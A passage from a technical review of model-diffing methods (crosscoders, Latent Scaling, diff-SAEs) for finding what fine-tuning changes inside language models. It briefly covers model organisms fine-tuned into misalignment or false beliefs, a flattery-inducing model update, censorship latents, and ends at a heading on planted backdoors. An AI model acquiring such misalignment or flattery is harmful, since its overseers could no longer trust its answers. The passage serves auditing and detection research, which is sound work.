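Mishra-Sharma and colleagues noticed that the two models always had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, and that the interpretable ones in each fired in similar contexts. Competition did not explain these patterns, and their toy model reproduced them only when they drew features from a common pool and varied how often a feature occurred in both models at once. A feature that seldom occurred in both at once was represented by a pair of exclusive latents, one for each model, although both models contained it.

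A crosscoder can also make the opposite mistake and treat a shared concept as exclusive to one model. Minder and colleagues trace this to two effects of the L1 penalty, one of which they call Complete Shrinkage. If chat tuning makes a weak concept much stronger, the penalty may shrink the base model's decoder vector to zero while keeping the chat model's. The latent then looks new in the chat model, and the base model's share of the concept is left in the reconstruction error.

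The other is Latent Decoupling. Suppose both models represent refusal in the same direction, but for partly overlapping sets of requests. A clear description would use three latents, one for requests where both models represent refusal and one for each model's remaining cases. The crosscoder can reconstruct the same activations with two exclusive latents, each covering all the cases in one model. The L1 penalty does not discourage this. If each latent fires with strength 1 and each decoder vector has length 3, one shared latent incurs a penalty of 6, and so do two exclusive latents together.

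A shortage of dictionary entries makes this error more likely, because it uses two latents instead of three. The shortage can therefore leave a truly exclusive feature without a latent and also make a shared concept look exclusive. An analyst might then see many exclusive latents and conclude that the crosscoder had captured the effects of fine-tuning, even if none of them represented the shift.

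BatchTopK reduces both effects. It has no penalty that shrinks decoder vectors. Where both models represent the concept, a shared latent also uses one slot instead of the two that a pair of exclusive latents would use, so BatchTopK favours the description with three latents if the dictionary has room for the extra entry.

### Testing a latent with Latent Scaling

To find false exclusive latents, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. It takes a latent that appears to write only to the fine-tuned model and asks how well the same latent would explain the original model's activations. For latent $j$, it finds the multiples $\beta$ and $\beta'$ that minimise

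$$\sum_{\text{tokens}} \lVert \beta f_j d_j' - x\rVert^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{\text{tokens}} \lVert \beta' f_j d_j' - x'\rVert^2$$

and then computes the ratio $\nu = \beta/\beta'$. A ratio near 0 means that the original model lacks the latent's content, and a ratio near 1 means that both models contain it equally. For example, if a latent fires on 1,000 tokens and the original model represents the concept just as strongly on 600 of them, $\nu$ is 0.6.

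Replacing the activations with parts of the crosscoder's output shows which effect is responsible. If the latent's content appears in the original model's reconstruction error, the cause is Complete Shrinkage. If it appears in the reconstruction, other latents represent it, which indicates Latent Decoupling.

An L1 crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B contained 109 pairs of one base-exclusive and one chat-exclusive latent whose decoder vectors had a cosine above 0.9. Some of these pairs often fired together, as Latent Decoupling predicts. About 60 percent fired mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the two models can represent a concept the same way but use it in different situations. Latents that fired more often also tended to have more of their content left in the base model's error, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Exclusive latents in L1 crosscoders may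 therefore fire often partly because some are shared concepts mislabelled as exclusive. Exclusive latents also fired more often in the BatchTopK crosscoder, where this correlation was absent, so mislabelling is probably not the whole explanation.

The test has a weakness that matters for small shifts. Suppose a latent correctly represents a shift of length $a$, and the original activation already has an average component $m$ in the same direction on the tokens where the latent fires. Then

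$$\nu = \frac{m}{m+a}$$

This formula follows from the definition above. If $m$ is twice $a$, $\nu$ is 0.67, which suggests a shared latent even though the shift is new. A ratio this large is plausible for a small shift, because the test uses activations without subtracting their mean. The encoder also tends to fire where the original component is already large. Latent Scaling is therefore better suited to detecting concepts that the original model lacks than to detecting small additions along a direction it already uses.

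### What does a count of zero mean?

Minder and colleagues compared L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders on five pairs of models. Three paired a base model with its chat version, one paired a chat model before and after fine-tuning on medical text, and one paired a reasoning model before and after further reinforcement learning. The table counts latents whose decoder vector for the earlier model was at most a fifth as long as the one for the later model. A latent is suspect if its $\nu$ exceeds 0.6.

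| Later model | L1: apparently exclusive | L1: suspect | BatchTopK: apparently exclusive | BatchTopK: suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Medical Gemma 2 2B | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning Qwen 1.5B | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

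For chat tuning, these figures are good evidence that BatchTopK gives more reliable labels. In the medical comparison, the L1 crosscoder was misleading, since 235 of its 246 apparently exclusive latents were suspect. The BatchTopK crosscoder had no false exclusive latents, but only because it had no exclusive latents, so this result doesn't show whether it would have detected a real one.

Latent Scaling suggests that the BatchTopK crosscoder did find something, since thirteen of its latents had a $\nu$ below 0.2, compared with seven in the L1 crosscoder. None of the thirteen met the decoder-length criterion, so checking only decoder lengths would have missed them. In the reasoning comparison, neither crosscoder had any latent below 0.2.

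Nobody knows how many latents the medical fine-tuning should have produced. It might have added few concepts and mostly strengthened existing ones, in which case a count near zero would be correct. Alternatively, the crosscoder might have failed to represent changes that were too small or too rare. The researchers do not report the length of the shift, so the result fits both explanations.

A separate experiment shows that the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders differ more in their labels than in what they capture. Minder and colleagues took activations from base Gemma 2 2B, added the chat model's contribution from selected latents, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from those of the unmodified chat model. When they replaced the base contributions of all latents with the chat contributions, both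 crosscoders closed about 59 percent of the gap over full responses and 78 percent over the first nine tokens they scored.

The researchers then ranked 3,176 latents from each crosscoder by relative decoder length and tested the top and bottom halves. With BatchTopK, the top half closed about 50 percent of the gap on the early tokens, while the bottom half closed 6 percent. With L1, this ranking did not identify the more important half. Ranking the same L1 latents by Latent Scaling did identify it, and on the early tokens this worked almost as well as BatchTopK.

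They also tried to remove the preference for shared latents by selecting $k$ latents separately for each model. This produced more apparently exclusive latents, but more of them showed Latent Decoupling, and the number that passed Latent Scaling did not increase. The researchers suggest that this preference helps prevent false exclusive latents. If so, it makes the list of exclusive latents more trustworthy, even though it also makes small shifts hard to represent.

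### Reserving latents for each model

A Dedicated Feature Crosscoder reserves some latents for each model before training. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* introduces this design and uses it to compare models with different architectures. The paper's crosscoder has 131,072 latents, with 5 percent reserved for each model and 90 percent shared. A latent reserved for one model has no decoder vector for the other, so it cannot become a shared latent during training.

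The paper tests this on synthetic activations with 2,048 concepts, of which 102 are exclusive to one model or the other. The new design, with its reserved latents, recovered more exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its lead was greatest when the dictionary had fewer latents than the data had concepts. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, which supports the idea that crosscoders are biased toward shared latents, but the delay was much shorter in the new design. Its drawback was a generally higher rate of false exclusive latents.

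The design also worked on two real models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. It found a latent exclusive to Qwen that controlled censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and one exclusive to Llama that controlled claims of American superiority. The standard crosscoder found only a broad and less exclusive version of the Qwen latent. Both designs had an FVE of 0.817, so the reconstruction score did not show which one isolated these differences better.

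The experiments do not show that reserved latents would capture a small shift. In the synthetic data, shared and exclusive concepts draw their strengths from the same range. An exclusive concept is at a disadvantage only because it occurs in one model, which halves the reduction in squared error from representing it. If it were also a twentieth as long as a shared concept, its squared length would be 400 times smaller, and a latent for it would reduce squared error by 1/800 as much as a latent for a shared concept of the same frequency. Reserving entries stops shared latents from taking the concept's place in the dictionary, but it doesn't make the concept longer. The paper also describes a single $k$ of 200 for the whole dictionary, which implies that a reserved latent still has to compete with the other latents to be active.

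Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, suggests using the method to monitor successive versions of the same model. Its example is the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, but the method has not yet passed a test on such a case. The paper reports that preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models found "mirror features", the same symmetry between exclusive latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen. Kassem and colleagues say that BatchTopK, designated shared latents and dedicated partitions all fail to solve the problem for narrow fine-tuning.

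The paper does not settle what causes the mirror features, but the reconstruction loss may explain them. A latent reserved for the fine-tuned model can represent anything in that model's activations, including content that the original model also has and the shared latents have not yet reconstructed. This leftover content can have a much larger squared length than a small fine-tuning shift. Although it is spread over many directions, representing some of them may still reduce the loss more than representing the shift. The same is true for the latents reserved for the original model, so training would push both sets towards similar features before it pushed either much towards what fine-tuning changed.

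## When is a shift large or concentrated enough to earn its own latent?

A dedicated latent has to pass both the dictionary test, which measures how much it reduces the loss over all of training, and the slot test, which measures how much error it removes each time it fires. Whether it passes depends on the relative shift $\rho$, the firing frequency $p$, the number of directions the shift covers, the shift's overlap with latents that are already active, and the capacity of the dictionary (the number of latents $D$ and the sparsity budget $k$).

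Take a single direction of the shift, with relative length $\rho_1$ and frequency $p_1$, and let $s$ be the share of its squared length that the active latents can already reconstruct. The dictionary test and the slot test are then roughly

$$p_1(1-p_1)(1-s)\,\rho_1^2 > B_D, \qquad (1-p_1)(1-s)\,\rho_1^2 > B_k$$

Here $B_D$ is how much the least useful latent reduces the loss, and $B_k$ is how much the weakest active latent reduces the error, both as fractions of $V$. In the earlier illustrative dictionary, with 16,384 latents and a $k$ of 64, these bars were 0.00055 percent and 0.14 percent. Each is a tenth of the corresponding average, a ratio that came from the scaling law of Gao and colleagues. The calculations below use the same bars, so their results are illustrative too.

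The two conditions differ only by a factor of $p_1$, so they are equally hard to meet when $p_1 = B_D/B_k$. If both bars are the same fraction of their averages, this frequency is $k/D$ (0.4 percent in the example), which is also how often an average latent fires. In that case, the main obstacle is slots for a shift that occurs more often than this and dictionary entries for a rarer one.

### One direction or several

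Suppose the shift has components along $q$ perpendicular directions. If these components always occur in the same proportions, their sum always points in the same direction, so a single latent can represent the whole shift.

Each shifted token might instead use only one of the $q$ directions. Fine-tuning on ten false facts, for example, could add a different vector for each fact. The shift keeps its full length on every shifted token, but each direction occurs with frequency $p/q$. A latent for one direction still removes the whole shift whenever it fires, but it reduces the loss about $1/q$ as much over training, so only the dictionary test gets harder to pass.

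The least favourable case is a shift that mixes all $q$ directions on every token, with strengths that vary independently and average to zero. Each component then has a typical length of $\rho/\sqrt{q}$. A latent for one direction reduces reconstruction loss by only $1/q$ as much, both over training and per firing, so both tests are harder to pass. Latent strengths cannot be negative, so each direction needs two latents, one for each sign, and each fires half as often. If the strengths do not average to zero, one latent can represent the average mixture, which is a fixed direction.

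The table applies this to a shift on 1 percent of training tokens with no overlap. Each cell gives the saving averaged over all tokens, then the saving per firing, both as percentages of $V$. The thresholds are 0.00055 and 0.14. The last column leaves out the halving for sign, but including it would not change any result.

| $\rho$ | One direction | Ten directions, one per token | Ten directions, all mixed |
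|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0004 and 0.04: fails both | 0.00004 and 0.04: fails both | 0.00004 and 0.004: fails both |
| 5% | 0.0025 and 0.25: passes both | 0.00025 and 0.25: fails the dictionary test | 0.00025 and 0.025: fails both |
| 20% | 0.04 and 4: passes both | 0.004 and 4: passes both | 0.004 and 0.4: passes both |

The shortest shift that passes has a $\rho$ of about 0.04 with one direction, 0.07 with ten directions used one at a time, and 0.12 with ten mixed. If the bars were at the average instead of a tenth of it, these lengths would be about three times as long, and the 20 percent shift would pass only with a single direction.

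Spreading a common shift across several directions can help it pass the slot test. A 5 percent shift on half of the tokens narrowly fails when it has one direction, because the decoder bias removes half of what a latent could save. If the shift rotates among ten directions, each occurs on only 5 percent of tokens and the bias removes much less. A latent for one direction then saves 0.24 percent of $V$ per firing, which is enough to pass.

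Singular value decomposition cannot show whether each token's shift lies along one direction or combines several, because it depends only on the average squared length along each direction, which is the same in both cases. This limitation applies to Chopra's decompositions for Gemma 3 1B, where the top direction at layer 22 accounted for 17 to 33 percent of the shift's variation. If that variation were a quarter as long as $\sqrt{V}$, with 25 percent of its squared length along the top direction on every token, a latent for that direction would remove about 1.6 percent of $V$ per firing. That is more than an average slot explains, so a long shift can earn a latent even when it is fairly spread out across directions.

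Kassem and colleagues describe the effects of narrow fine-tuning as concentrated in one or two dominant latents of their Delta-Crosscoder. They found one for each of the two false-fact organisms and two for each organism trained on harmful advice, one controlling misalignment and the other refusal. However, they tested only the three highest-ranked latents per organism, so they could not have found a more dispersed effect. When they enlarged the dictionary to about 114,000 latents, about six related latents appeared in place of one or two. The number of directions in a shift is therefore hard to infer from the number of latents a dictionary assigns to it.

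### What the active latents already express

The earlier calculation treated overlap with one active latent. With several, what matters is how well they can reconstruct the shift together:

$$s = 1 - \frac{\min_{c}\,\big\lVert \delta - \sum_{i\,\text{active}} c_i d_i\big\rVert^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

The fit treats each coefficient $c_i$ as a change in the strength of a latent that is already active. A dedicated latent can reduce the loss only by removing error that remains after this fit. In the table, the 5 percent shift with one direction would drop to the slot bar if $s$ reached 0.44.

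An overlap of that size is unlikely to happen by chance. In a 4,096-dimensional space, 64 active decoder vectors pointing in random directions would cover on average only 64/4,096, or 1.6 percent, of the shift's squared length. Overlap matters when the shift resembles something the dictionary already describes. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) gives the example of a dictionary without a latent for New York City, which can still identify the city if it has one latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state.

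The dictionary may already contain a latent that points along the shift. The emergent misalignment studies, for example, found latents for "toxic persona" content that fired more strongly after fine-tuning. If such a latent is inactive, using it takes a slot, so it must pass the slot test just as a new latent would. But its presence makes the other test harder for a dedicated latent to pass, because the dedicated latent can add only the accuracy that the existing one lacks.

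There is little direct evidence about how much real shifts overlap with other directions. For one organism trained on risky financial advice, Kassem and colleagues compared their main misalignment latent with known persona directions and found cosines of 0.171 and 0.175, so each direction accounts for about 3 percent of the latent's squared length. Each comparison covers only one direction, however, and many active latents together could account for more. Latent Scaling, the test Minder and colleagues developed, also fits one latent at a time. Estimating $s$ requires fitting all the active latents at once.

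Dictionaries also create overlap during training. For the benchmark *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 known features. When they made features occur together more often, SAEs explained more variance but their latents matched the true features slightly less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to latents that mix correlated features. A shift that accompanies certain topics could be mixed with those topics' features in the same way.

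### How often must a concept occur?

Templeton and colleagues ran the best-known version of the dictionary test, using SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents that they trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a phrase naming a concept, took the five most active latents on the last token, and judged whether any was specific to that concept. Claude could list every London borough, but even the largest SAE had latents for only about 60 percent of them.

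"Scaling Monosemanticity" examined 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. The more often a concept's name appeared in text similar to the training data, the more likely the concept was to have a latent. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50 percent chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. In the largest dictionary, 65 percent of the latents had stopped firing, which left about 12 million live ones and a threshold of around one mention in 12 million tokens.

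For 16,384 live latents, the same rule gives a threshold of about 0.006 percent of tokens. A shift on 1 percent of tokens is 160 times as frequent as that. But the rule describes concepts whose latents are strong enough to rank among the top five on a token. A latent for the 5 percent shift would save 0.25 percent of $V$ each time it fires, while an average slot saves 1.4 percent. If only frequency times squared length matters, the shift must occur 5.6 times as often as an average concept, or on about 0.03 percent of tokens. By this calculation, the bar for adding a latent to the dictionary is about a sixth of the one assumed above.

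The true threshold is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers counted only exact names with a space on each side. A latent for a country, for instance, often also fires on descriptions of it, so latents near the threshold fire more often than the counts suggest. The researchers also could not separate the effect of the SAE's training data from that of Claude's, since the two were very similar.

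#### Later tests with known features

Synthetic data avoid both problems, because the experimenter knows how often each feature occurs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on 100-dimensional data containing 3,200 true features. The features' frequencies ranged from about 6 percent down to 0.0003 percent, and an average of 20 were active at once, matching the SAEs' sparsity target. The paper compared TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU (the design with learned thresholds described earlier) and Matryoshka SAEs, the last of which also train smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one. All four types explained 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

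About 54 percent of the features in this experiment occurred more often than one time in 3,200, the threshold given by the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet. TopK came fairly close to recovering that share. If the other three types recovered features strictly in order of frequency, they stopped at features that occurred on roughly 3 percent of samples, about 90 times the threshold. The experiment confirms that dictionaries learn frequent features first, but it also shows that a dictionary with enough latents can still fail to learn the rare ones.

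One result on *SynthSAEBench* is more favourable. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a dictionary with one latent for each of the benchmark's 16,384 features. On the least frequent quarter of features, its F1 score, which combines the share of a latent's firings that are correct with the share of true cases it detects, was about 0.95. The two findings are compatible because even the benchmark's rarest features fire with a probability of 0.05 percent, eight times the threshold that the rule gives for 16,384 latents. The rarest features in the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues were about a hundred times below the threshold for their dictionary. Their features also interfered with each other more, since 20 active features shared 100 dimensions, compared with about 34 sharing 768 in the benchmark.

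Chanin (2026) relies on the frequency rule in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, which assumes that a dictionary with 4,096 latents learns roughly the 4,096 most frequent features of the same benchmark. Michaud and colleagues' model predicts this order, and they cite the Claude 3 Sonnet result as consistent with it.

None of these experiments tested features as short as a small fine-tuning shift. The synthetic features all had similar average lengths. In the closest variation, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso let each feature's strength vary more between firings. Decoder vectors then matched the true directions better, but every SAE became worse at firing on the right samples because interference from other features obscured the weak firings. A shift that is always weak would be obscured in the same way, without the improvement in decoder vectors.

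### Does a larger dictionary help if k stays fixed?

The scaling law of Gao and colleagues also shows how each bar depends on $D$ and $k$. The table lists the slopes calculated from this law, as percentages of $V$.

| Latents $D$ | Budget $k$ | Value of one more latent | Value of one more slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 64 | 0.0003 | 0.09 |
| 262,144 | 64 | 0.00001 | 0.09 |
| 16,384 | 128 | 0.0003 | 0.04 |

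Making the dictionary 16 times larger reduces the value of an extra latent by a factor of 27 but leaves the value of a slot almost unchanged. Doubling $k$ mainly reduces the value of a slot instead. A larger dictionary with the same $k$ therefore helps a shift that fails only the dictionary test.

The 5 percent shift in the earlier table that rotates among ten directions would now get its latents. The one that mixes ten directions still would not, because each latent would reduce the loss too little each time it fired. The 2 percent shift with a single direction would need a slightly larger dictionary and about three times as many slots.

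The law also contains a term that depends only on $k$. With a $k$ of 64, this term leaves about 19 percent of the variance unexplained however large the dictionary becomes. This can't hold without limit because, as Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent, though we would learn nothing from it about the structure of the activations. A milder form of this could hide a fine-tuning shift. A dictionary with many spare latents could learn two versions of its baking latent, one with the shift included in its decoder vector and one without. Either version would use only one active slot, so the shift would have no latent of its own.

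Larger dictionaries do divide existing latents in this way, though usually by meaning. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. They also found earthquake latents in the two larger dictionaries with no counterpart in the nearby part of the smallest one, so extra capacity can add new concepts too. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a more pessimistic summary of later work, in which many of the additional latents are narrower versions of existing ones, such as separate latents for commas, periods and question marks.

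Michaud and colleagues give a formula for how bad this could become. Suppose feature frequency falls with rank as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it has $n$ latents. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features with at least one latent grows only as

$$D^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

The real values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are unknown. If $\alpha$ were 0.5 and $\beta$ were 0.1, for example, a dictionary ten times larger would represent only 5.4 times as many features.

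Enlarging the dictionary also requires more data. Gao and colleagues found that the number of training tokens needed for convergence grew as $D^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. At that rate, a dictionary 16 times larger would get only about 38 percent as many tokens per latent. Templeton and colleagues argue that the data should grow in proportion to $D$ if every feature must appear a fixed number of times before the dictionary learns it. Gao and colleagues accept that the slower growth they found in token requirements must eventually break down.

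Raising $k$ can also leave fewer latents live. When Kassem and colleagues doubled $k$ from 200 to 400 in ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders, they recovered no more of their model organisms, and the share of dead latents rose for five of the eight organisms for which they give figures. For the Qwen model trained on extreme-sports advice, it rose from 13 to 64 percent, which left about 6,400 live latents instead of 15,600. The FVE barely changed. The extra slots made the slot test easier to pass, but the loss of live latents may have made the dictionary test harder, so the experiment does not show that slots were unimportant.

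### Unrewarded or undetectable?

A dictionary might also miss a shift because the training data contain too little evidence of it. Random matrix theory gives a benchmark for this, known as the spiked-covariance threshold. Suppose the activations vary equally in all $d$ dimensions, except that one direction has extra variance, equal to $\theta$ times the usual amount. From $n$ independent samples, principal component analysis can begin to recover that direction only when

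$$\theta > \sqrt{d/n}$$

For 4,096 dimensions and 200 million tokens, the number on which Kassem and colleagues trained, the threshold is 0.0045. The usual variance per direction is $V/d$, and a shift adds $p(1-p)\rho^2 V$, so

$$\theta = d\,p(1-p)\,\rho^2$$

A 5 percent shift on 1 percent of tokens has a $\theta$ of about 0.10, which is 22 times the threshold. Even the 2 percent shift, which failed both tests in the table, has a $\theta$ of 0.016, more than three times the threshold. The data are sufficient to find the direction of the 2 percent shift, but reconstruction loss does not reward a latent for it.

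More data does not change how large or concentrated a shift must be to earn its own latent. Quadrupling the number of tokens halves the detection threshold, but the latent still reduces the loss by the same amount per token. Training the same dictionary for longer may give it more chances to learn a latent for a shift that already meets the requirements, but it does not lower them.

The threshold is only a rough guide to real activations. Nearby tokens in a document resemble each other, so 200 million tokens provide fewer than 200 million independent samples. If they provided only 2 million, the threshold would rise to 0.045, which the 5 percent shift would still exceed but the 2 percent shift would not. Real activations also vary far more in some directions than in others, so a 10 percent increase in variance along one direction would not stand out, although it might if the original activations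 hardly vary in that direction. Subtracting the two models' activations on the same text avoids much of this problem.

Finding a direction from millions of tokens is also easier than recognising the shift on one token. When a 5 percent shift occurs on 1 percent of tokens, repeating the earlier estimate with 4,096 dimensions instead of 960 still gives nearly six false firings for every correct one. More training data would not reduce this noise.

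The benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso shows that a linear classifier can detect a feature in the activations even when an SAE has no good latent for it. They trained a logistic regression probe on labelled data for each of the 4,096 most frequent features. The probes had an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAEs, with 4,096 latents, reached about 0.88. The comparison favours the probes, since an SAE gets no labels and has to divide its capacity among all 16,384 features.

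Training can also fail to reach the lowest loss. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on synthetic features, some of which occurred only together with others. Every SAE reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full set of features. The latent closest to a true feature typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with it, and the SAEs activated about ten times too many latents. The runs covered ten of 165 planned settings, so other settings may behave differently.

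Korznikov and colleagues saw a similar failure when every feature occurred equally often. With the same data, dictionary size and average number of active latents, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the 3,200 features, while BatchTopK recovered three of them.

### What to measure before expecting a latent

An analyst who has both models can estimate most of these quantities before training a crosscoder, or with a dictionary that already exists:

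- The average shift, on the same mix of text that the dictionary will see and without the first token. If each model has its own decoder bias, the biases can absorb this part, so it should be subtracted before the next steps.
- The length of the remaining shift on each token, divided by $\sqrt{V}$. The distribution matters more than the average, because a 5 percent shift on every token and a 50 percent shift on one token in 100 have the same mean square. If a few huge directions dominate $V$, they should come out first.
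- The number of directions, from singular value decomposition. If there are several, clustering the shifts by direction can show whether tokens use them one at a time or mix them.
- The overlap $s$, from a least-squares fit of the shift to the decoder vectors of the latents active on each token.
- The number of live latents, the loss saved by the least useful of them, and the error removed by the weakest active latent on tokens where the shift occurs. Removing latents one at a time from a trained dictionary of the intended size gives both bars.
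- The variance of the original activations along the shift, which determines how often an encoder would mistake ordinary content for it.

If a latent should exist according to these figures but the trained dictionary has none, the analyst can insert one by hand and continue training. If the loss falls and the latent remains, the original run missed a lower-loss solution. If the latent changes to represent something else or falls out of use, keeping it does not lower the loss at that $D$ and $k$.

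## Does training on the difference recover what reconstruction missed?

If a dictionary misses the fine-tuning shift because the shift is a small share of $V$, a dictionary trained only on the shift should find it. Researchers have trained such dictionaries for a chat-tuned model and for a model with a planted backdoor. For narrowly fine-tuned model organisms, they have also tried a compromise that keeps the reconstruction loss and adds a loss on the difference.

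Ordinary reconstruction leaves a gap that training on the difference could close. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reports that an SAE trained on a base model still explained 94 percent of the variance after post-training, the stages of training that turn a base model into a finished one. But the token-by-token cosines between the true change from reinforcement learning and the change in the SAE's reconstructions were only 0.26 and 0.32. Squaring these cosines shows that the reconstructed change can account for at most 7 to 10 percent of the squared length of the true change, even with the best rescaling. If anything, the latents over-responded to the change, as one would expect if a small shift pushes many latents across their thresholds.

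### What changes when the shift is the whole target

A latent for a shift of length $a$ on a fraction $p$ of tokens can save at most $p(1-p)a^2$, whichever target the dictionary has. What changes is how this compares with the savings of other latents. If $V_\delta$ is the variance of $\delta$ over all tokens, the saving as a share of the diff-SAE's target is

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,a^2}{V_\delta} = \frac{V}{V_\delta}\;p(1-p)\,\rho^2$$

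Kumar found that the size of the difference relative to the activation variance in SmolLM2-360M ranged from 0.64 percent at layer 14 to 5.33 percent at layer 26. The factor $V/V_\delta$ would then lie between about 19 and 156.

The earlier example shift had a $\rho$ of 0.05 on 1 percent of tokens. If $V_\delta$ is 1 percent of $V$, a latent for this shift would save 0.25 percent of $V_\delta$ over training and 25 percent each time it fires. The average bars for a dictionary of the earlier size and FVE were 0.0055 percent per latent and 1.4 percent per slot, so the shift easily passes both tests.

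If a diff-SAE finds the shift, that does not prove that the shift's small share of $V$ was the obstacle. Subtraction removes the rest of the activation from the encoder's input as well as from the target, so ordinary content along the shift no longer causes false firings. It also removes the content that gives shared latents their advantage in a crosscoder. It would be more informative if a diff-SAE missed a shift that was long and frequent relative to the rest of $\delta$, because the shift's small share of $V$ could not explain that failure.

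### Chat tuning on Gemma 2 2B

Clément Dumas, Julian Minder and Neel Nanda made the comparison in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, using layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. To see how much of the difference in behavior each dictionary captures, they passed edited base activations through the chat model's later layers, as in the crosscoder test described earlier. They then measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the resulting next-token predictions and the chat model's own, and compared it with the divergence for unedited base activations.

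They then added either the difference that the dictionary reconstructs or the part that it misses:

$$x + (\hat{x}'-\hat{x}) \qquad\text{or}\qquad x + (e'-e)$$

The two additions sum to $\delta$, so adding both would restore the chat model's activation exactly. The table shows the share of the divergence that each removed on its own.

| Dictionary | Reconstructed difference | Error |
|---|---|---|
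| Crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| Diff-SAE | 88% | 30% |

The crosscoder's error affected the predictions as much as its reconstruction did. The rows add up to more than 100 percent because the divergence isn't proportional to how much of the shift is missing. For example, if the divergence grew with the square of the missing length, two halves of a shift along one direction would each recover 75 percent.

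Minder and colleagues ran the same test for crosscoders and also scored the start of each response separately. Over full responses, the error did slightly better than the reconstruction, but over the first nine tokens they scored, it did less than half as well as the reconstruction. The two models' predictions differ most at the start, where they diverged more than three times as much as over full responses.

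Much of the early difference seems to depend on the template tokens, which separate the user's messages from the model's. Using the chat model's activations only at these tokens brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's as using the half of the latents ranked as more chat-specific. About 40 percent of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents also fired mainly on template tokens. When a shift is concentrated on a few tokens, a latent that represents it can remove a large error each time it fires, which may be why the crosscoder represented this part of the change fairly well.

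#### Is the diff-SAE just larger?

The diff-SAE had many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder, so its better result could have come from its size. Dumas, Minder and Nanda therefore trained a diff-SAE with only 2,304 latents, equal to the number of dimensions in the activation. This smaller diff-SAE had an FVE of 76 percent and still recovered 82 percent of the divergence.

They also repeated the test with only the latents that have a low Latent Scaling ratio $\nu$, which means the base model contains little of their content. At cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.6, the crosscoder and an ordinary SAE trained on the chat model recovered about 10 to 20 percent of the divergence, while the small diff-SAE recovered 37 and 55 percent.

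This is good evidence that the advantage doesn't depend on having more dictionary entries. But the control kept $k$ at 100, and the crosscoder also averaged about 100 active latents. The diff-SAE could use all of its active latents for the difference, while the crosscoder also had to describe everything else in the activations. So the experiment can't separate the effect of the new target from the effect of having more active latents available for the shift.

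The SAE trained on the chat model had far more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder, and they fired about as often as its shared latents. This SAE used the ordinary reconstruction loss, so the crosscoder's shortage of chat-specific latents must come at least partly from having to reconstruct two models' activations, not only from the shift's small share of $V$. But recovering most of the behavioral difference required training on $\delta$.

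Dumas and colleagues suggest that part of $\delta$ is noise with no effect on behavior, because the diff-SAE recovered more of the divergence than the chat SAE despite a lower FVE (82 percent compared with 91). The two FVEs have different denominators, so this comparison only weakly supports the claim. The missing 18 percent of the variance can't all be noise, because adding it alone recovered 30 percent of the divergence.

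The main limitation is that chat tuning is a broad change. Galichin and colleagues found that it can rotate a sizeable minority of activations by a large angle, even on ordinary web text. The experiment shows that a crosscoder leaves much of a large, behaviorally important difference in its error, but it does not test whether a diff-SAE would recover a small shift from narrow fine-tuning.

#### Steering with latents of the difference

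In *SAE on activation differences*, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025) looked at what individual latents do. They trained a BatchTopK diff-SAE with about 18,000 latents on the same layer of the same two models. To choose which latents to study, they found tokens where the models' predictions differed strongly and estimated which decoder vectors would most reduce that difference.

One latent seemed to suppress certain phrases. This was tested in a hybrid model with base layers up to layer 13 and chat layers after it. When the model continued an opening greeting, 42 percent of 1,000 continuations offered help with questions "or concerns". Steering with the latent lowered this to 2 percent. Another latent controlled role-play, and steering against it removed role-play from the chat model's answers. A third made the model express uncertainty even about questions with definite answers.

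The researchers describe these findings as preliminary. The method shows that a diff-SAE contains latents that affect behavior, but it relies on the models' outputs to find them, and the researchers wrote prompts specifically for role-play and uncertainty. Finding such latents would be harder for an analyst who did not know what to look for. In the comments, one of the researchers noted that base and chat models differ in too many ways and suggested comparing checkpoints that are closer together.

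### A planted backdoor

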